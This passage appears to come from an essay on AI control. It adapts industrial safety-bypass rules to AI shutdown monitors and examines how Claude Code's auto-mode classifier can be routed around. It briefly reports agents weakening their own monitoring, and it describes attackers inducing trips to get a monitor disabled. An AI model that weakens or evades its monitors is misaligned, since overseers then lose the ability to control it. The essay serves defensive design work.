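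Instrumentation Tools recommends review and approval before a bypass begins, a visible signal while it is active, and audits of bypass use. The Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Temporary Instrumentation and Controls Bypass* also recommends locks and unshared passwords. Kenexis, a safety consultancy, says that no device should stay in bypass indefinitely. Hauge and Lundteigen want each shift to tell the next which bypasses are active, and Step Change in Safety's *Human Factors in Critical Communications* cites guidance from the offshore regulator that calls for the same.

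Most of this carries over to AI:

| Rule in a process plant | Equivalent for an AI shutdown |
|---|---|
| Named approval | A named person outside the team that lost work approves the bypass, after someone has assessed what it would let through |
| Time limit | The bypass expires after a few hours |
| Substitute protection | The agent loses its internet access, or a person watches it, while the monitor is off |
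| Logging | A live list gives the scope, reason, approver and expiry time of every bypass |
| Return to service | Software switches the shutdown back on, and a test alarm confirms that it still trips |

A person should approve each bypass, and agents shouldn't hold the credentials that create one. OpenAI's agents weakened their own monitoring in October because they read ordinary coding instructions as permission. An approver also has to be reachable at night. If nobody is, the system should stay stopped, and the company should count those lost hours when it decides how many approvers to appoint.

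**Time limits.** A time limit is easy to defeat by renewal, since a four-hour bypass renewed six times a day is permanent. A company can prevent this by also limiting total bypass time, for example to 40 hours a month (about 5.6% of the time) for each type of job. Beyond that, the team would have to propose a design change. This would have caught the stopgap at Guam, which staff carried over into the next version of the software.

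The substitute protection has to cover the same danger as the monitor it replaces. Cutting off the internet helps against an agent that might steal data, but not against one that might sabotage the company's own code. Ideally, the substitute also removes whatever may have caused the trips. If web pages are the suspected source, an agent without internet access can't read any new ones, and an outsider who wanted the monitor switched off gains little from succeeding.

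A log of bypass requests is useful only if someone reads it, so one person should be responsible for checking it for patterns, such as a team that asks for a bypass before every deadline. The number of requests is also an early measure of how annoyed people are. If it doubles in a month, the shutdown is probably close to losing their support, even if the number of spurious trips hasn't changed.

Hauge and Lundteigen ask for written instructions on removing a bypass and verifying that it is gone. Software can remove the bypass automatically, an advantage over a plant where someone has to remember to take out a wire. The removal still needs verifying, because a monitor that has been off for four hours may come back with an old configuration or fail to reconnect to the jobs it is supposed to watch.

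A temporary bypass under these rules can be safer than a slightly higher threshold, though it looks more drastic. The bypass is visible to everyone and ends the same day, whereas the new threshold applies to every job from then on, and after a few months people will take it for the normal setting. Hauge and Lundteigen say that plants should always treat a software change to a safety system as a modification of that system, and an AI company would do well to treat a new threshold the same way.

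### A shutdown that nobody can bypass

A company could instead build a shutdown without any bypass. Annoyed operators would then be unable to switch it off, and an attacker who induced trips would have no obvious way to complete the third link. This design would also protect against an approver who gives in to pressure, which logging cannot prevent.

The disadvantage of a shutdown without a bypass is that people may work around it. They could move a job to a computer that the monitor doesn't cover, use another company's model, or do by hand what the agent wasn't allowed to do. The German factory workers who defeated machine guards needed only 12 minutes on average. Nobody approves or logs such a workaround, and it has no expiry date. Also, if the monitor breaks, all the work stops until someone repairs it. That may persuade managers to remove the shutdown mechanism altogether, as China's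 regulator did with its circuit breaker.

An invented comparison gives an idea of how much workarounds matter. Suppose the monitor catches 90% of dangerous cases. If nobody can bypass it but a tenth of the work moves somewhere unmonitored, it protects against 81% of the danger. Now suppose there is a controlled bypass, active for 2% of the work, with substitutes that catch half as much as the monitor. Protection is then

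0.98 × 90% + 0.02 × 45% = 89.1%

The shutdown without a bypass does as well only if no more than 1% of the work moves elsewhere. This comparison assumes that danger is spread evenly across jobs. If people request bypasses mainly for the riskiest jobs, the controlled bypass does worse than the comparison suggests, but those jobs are probably also the first to move elsewhere.

The choice therefore depends largely on whether the company can prevent bypasses. A company can enforce a strict shutdown if it controls all the computers capable of running its most powerful model, because the job can't run anywhere else, but not if it sells a coding agent to people with their own computers.

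A designer can also combine the two, with a few stops that nobody can override and a controlled bypass for the rest. These strict stops should cover irreversible harms that the monitor rarely confuses with harmless work. There should also be a legitimate way to get the same thing done, so that a person with a good reason doesn't need to invent a workaround.

### Hard denials and suspended rules in Claude Code

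Anthropic designed the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode never to approve a small group of actions, such as sending a user's code or secrets to an outside destination. Users can't get an exception by asking. To go ahead, they have to run the command themselves or switch out of auto mode. Organizations can add their own rules to this group, and these hold even when a user asks for the action.

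A user who runs the blocked command themselves makes an exception for that command only, and the classifier still checks everything Claude does, whereas a user who leaves auto mode removes the classifier from all later actions until they switch back. Many users already know the second route, since Anthropic reports that 62% have ever used the mode that bypasses permissions or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands.

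Auto mode also suspends the broad exemptions that users set up earlier. A rule that allows almost anything, such as one that permits every command beginning with "python", has no effect while auto mode is on, though narrow rules still let commands through without a check. The suspended rules stay in the user's settings, so users have little reason to object. A broad exemption that somebody created out of fatigue a year ago no longer lets commands skip the classifier.

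But the suspended rules take effect again as soon as the user switches to another mode. A developer who leaves auto mode to get one blocked upload through also revives the old exemption for "python", perhaps having forgotten it exists. If the developer then forgets to switch back, a single refusal has led to a much wider bypass than anyone wanted. The rules for process plants suggest a remedy. Claude Code could offer a release for the one blocked action, record who used it and why, and return to auto mode as soon as the action finishes. For actions that Anthropic never wants the classifier to approve, the user would still have to type the command.
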